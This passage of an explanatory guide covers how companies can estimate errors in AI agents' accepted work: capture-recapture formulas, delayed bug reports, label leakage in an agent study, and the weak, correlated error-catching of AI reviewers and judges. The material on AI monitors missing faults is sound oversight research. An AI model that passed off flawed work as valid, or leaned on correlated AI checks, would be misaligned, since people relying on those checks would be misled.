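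With only 15 errors to go on, the 95 per cent interval for the user's catch rate runs from about 36 to 80 per cent. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend reporting such intervals because they are more informative than a single number. For two reviewers, El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend a version of the formula by the statistician Chapman, which still works when the lists have nothing in common:

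total errors ≈ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

In the example, it gives 19.8. If nobody recorded which errors both reviewers found, the company can't use either formula. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes an alternative that uses the inspectors' results from several separate items.

### Shared blind spots

Capture–recapture assumes that the user and the auditor find errors independently, so the auditor finding an error makes it no more likely that the user also found it. People who trained together, follow the same checklist or read the same reassuring summary from the agent may overlook the same errors.

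Suppose the work really contains 30 errors. The user and the auditor find the same 12 and 15 as before, but ten of the errors involve refunds, which neither of them thinks to test. The formula still gives 20, and nothing in the two lists would reveal the mistake. Yet 12 errors escaped both reviewers instead of two, and the user's catch rate is 40 per cent instead of 60.

Reviewers who specialise cause the opposite problem. If the user checks calculations and the auditor checks security, they may find only three of the same errors, and the estimate jumps to 60. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of research papers flagged largely different paragraphs. A small overlap between such reviewers could just mean they were looking for different things.

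In practice the estimates tend to be too low, because some errors are harder for everyone to find. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two inspectors looking for 30 defects under 48 sets of conditions. When each inspector had a 72 per cent chance of finding any given defect, the typical estimate from Chapman's formula was 30. When each inspector had only an 8 per cent chance of finding any given one of 20 harder defects, the typical estimate was 14.

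Tests on real inspections gave similar results. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used inspections by NASA professionals of documents with 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates were generally too low, and the researchers found no version of the method accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. El-Emam and Laitenberger are more favourable to using two inspectors to decide whether work needs another inspection, but they found that the decisions were often right less than 70 per cent of the time. Unless the reviewers specialised, a company should treat the estimated number of missed errors as a minimum.

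Both papers also cite evidence in favour of self-reports. When professional document inspectors estimated what share of the defects they had found, their median error was zero. Overestimates and underestimates balanced out, so individual inspectors could still have been far off. But the result suggests that professionals can sometimes judge how thorough their inspection was, which the programmers in the coding experiment failed to do with their confidence ratings.

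### Errors that surface later

A company can also wait for errors to show up in bug reports, urgent fixes, reversals and incidents. Most companies already record these, so collecting them takes little extra work.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) after developers accepted them. Within 30 days, 4.5 per cent of AI agents' changes needed a verified fix, 1.62 times the rate for changes by people. The information available at acceptance was similar for changes that later needed a fix and those that did not, so a company would struggle to pick out the faulty ones without reading the code.

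Reversals are rarer and usually more serious. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked 26,283 accepted changes for 90 days each. Developers reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, and changes by another agent, Devin, about 1.3 times as often as human changes. Reversal rates for three other agents did not differ detectably from the human rate. But a team may reverse a change because its plans have changed, even if the code has no fault.

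Whether anyone notices an error also depends on luck. The billing function's fault stays hidden until a member gets a refund. Suppose users have accepted 40 functions with faults like this, and each fault has a 10 per cent chance per month of causing a problem that someone notices. The company will know about four of them after one month, about 11 after three months and about 29 after a year. If it compares last year's work with last month's, its users will appear to have improved even if they are accepting as many errors as before.

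*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that choices such as how long to follow the code can determine a study's conclusion. The choice of measure also matters. The paper cites a study of 182 software projects, which found that agents' code survived about as well as people's but needed more changes to fix defects.

Automatic tools can find some faults without the wait. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran a code-quality checker on 1,210 accepted bug fixes written by agents, comparing each project before and after the fix. Most of the new problems made the code harder to maintain. Bugs were less common but often severe. The paper concludes that acceptance does not reliably reflect quality.

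### Complete work and valid work

Auditors can quickly check that the agent delivered everything the user requested, but complete work can still be wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company, including designers and data scientists, 30 minutes to complete a data-science hiring assessment with a coding agent. They scored completeness and validity separately.

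The task was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions said that the data deliberately omitted who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute label. Without intervention, the agent tended to do this in a circular way, an error data scientists call label leakage. For example, it might label people who work long hours as likely to leave, then use working hours to predict that label. The model appears more than 90 per cent accurate, but only because it reproduces the rule the agent used to create the labels.

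Fifteen participants submitted a trained model, and 11 of those models had label leakage. None of the 11 participants noticed, although four of them were among the more expert.

Participants who delegated more finished more of the task. The rank correlation between their involvement and the completeness of their work was −0.59. How they reviewed the agent's work made a large difference to completeness and a much smaller one to validity.

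| Main way of reviewing | Participants | Average completeness | Average validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked over the surface | 9 | 79% | 52% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 46% | 53% |
| Criticised and redirected the agent | 4 | 16% | 62% |

An employer who measured only completeness would have ranked the surface reviewers first. According to the paper's abstract, people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weak. In the closest test, participants who understood their own work well scored 62 per cent for validity and those who did not scored 51 per cent, a gap that could be due to chance. Also, participants who never trained a model could not lose marks for leakage.

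Asking agents to check their own work did not help. One designer asked the agent, "Does this MVP prototype include all of these requirements?" (an MVP is a basic first version of a product). Another participant had several agents criticise one another. Both participants submitted complete work without noticing the leakage.

Participants' opinions did not reliably indicate the quality of their work either. Those who had trusted AI more beforehand were more confident in the result (correlation 0.68) and more satisfied with the AI (0.53), but their work was not detectably more complete or more valid. Seven of the 12 novices also took a less active part than they had said they would, though they had been describing their usual work rather than this task. Ma and colleagues present these findings as a source of hypotheses because the study was small and covered only one company and one task.

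### When the auditor is wrong

Ma and colleagues' own grading shows how an audit can go wrong. An AI model suggested 160 scores, and two experts checked them and corrected 15. Most corrections concerned the modelling, where the AI grader sometimes missed the leakage. The agent used an Anthropic model and the grader was an OpenAI model, so using a grader from a different developer did not prevent these misses.

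A company can allow for an auditor's mistakes if it knows how common they are. If s is the auditor's catch rate and f is the auditor's false alarm rate, then:

true error rate = (observed rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

Suppose an auditor flags 5 per cent of accepted work. If the auditor catches 57 per cent of faulty items and never flags a correct one, the true error rate is about 8.8 per cent. If the auditor also wrongly flags 2 per cent of correct items, the true error rate is about 5.5 per cent. The company can estimate the auditor's catch rate and false-alarm rate by giving the auditor some work with planted errors and some work it knows to be correct.

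False alarms also distort capture–recapture estimates. If three of the six items that only the auditor flagged turn out to be correct, the estimated total number of errors falls from 20 to 16 and the user's estimated catch rate rises from 60 to 75 per cent.

If a company rechecks only the items on which the user and the auditor disagree, every correction makes the user look better, and errors that both missed stay hidden. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) avoided this in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, which tested AI reviewers on 90 code changes by agents. They rechecked all 90 ground-truth answers and changed 11, eight from "wrong" to "correct" and three the other way. A company that can't recheck everything should at least include a random sample of the items on which the user and the auditor agreed.

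### AI auditors

AI reviewers are cheap to run, but they miss many errors. Shen and colleagues tested three Claude models, each at three levels of effort, on changes that had all passed a standard set of tests. Every combination of model and effort level accepted at least 45 per cent of the wrong changes. Overall, the reviewers accepted 288 of 315 correct changes and 290 of 495 wrong ones, so they were only about 1.6 times as likely to accept a correct change as a wrong one. They were about 4.8 times as likely to reject a wrong change as a correct one, so a rejection is a good reason to have a person look.

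Adding more AI auditors helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had AI models judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information is:

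n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The models also made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent judges who each err on 8 per cent of items would both be wrong on about 0.6 per cent. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 5 per cent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer can only check code against itself unless it has a separate statement of what the code should do. If so, an auditor of the billing function needs the refund rule as well as the code.

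AI review can still help when the reviewer shares errors with the model whose work it checks. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed their own code, which researchers had proved insecure, and recognised the problem in 70 of 89 cases. All the code was insecure, so the experiment did not measure how often the models would object to secure code.

### Tasks with no single right answer

Two competent auditors may disagree about a marketing plan or a choice of statistical method without either being wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives human disagreement as one possible reason why different kinds of AI grader differ from human scores in the same places. An audit of such work can still look for definite faults. Ma and colleagues, for example, accepted any reasonable substitute for the missing data but marked participants down for leakage.

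Auditors should write down the requirements before they see the work, because afterwards it is easy to demand something nobody asked for. In 32 of the 55 changes that the code-review study classed as wrong, the failing test may have checked something the original request did not require. Where auditors still disagree, the company can report a range. If both auditors consider four items in 100 faulty and only one of them objects to another six, the error rate is between 4 and 10 per cent. To find out whether the agent swayed the user on matters of judgement, the company would have to randomly assign which option the agent favours, as Herdagdelen and colleagues did.

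### Who can afford an audit

Someone working alone can swap a few accepted items with a colleague each month. This is better than rechecking their own work, since they would probably miss the same errors again. But even if the colleague finds nothing wrong in 20 items, the true error rate could be as high as 14 per cent. Keeping a list of errors found later takes almost no time and at least shows which kinds of error the person tends to miss.

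For a company, the main expense is skilled labor. Auditing 200 functions at half an hour each takes 100 hours. AI review is far cheaper. Shen and colleagues paid $23.30 for 270 reviews by the largest of the three models, or about nine cents each. The company could have AI review everything and people check whatever it rejects, as long as people also audit a random sample of what it accepts.

An auditor can also check risky work more heavily, provided they weight the results by each group's share of accepted work. Suppose a tenth of accepted functions handle payments, and the auditor finds ten errors in 100 of those and two in 100 of the others. The overall error rate is (0.1 × 10) + (0.9 × 2) = 2.8 per cent, whereas pooling the 200 functions would give 6 per cent.

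The agent's maker has far more sessions to sample from and can compare versions of the agent across thousands of users. But it often doesn't know exactly what a user wanted or what happened to the work after it left the product, and its privacy rules may prevent anyone from reading the sessions. It can overcome these limits by paying users who volunteer to share their work and their later corrections. Since the maker has a commercial interest in the result, an outside auditor should draw the sample.
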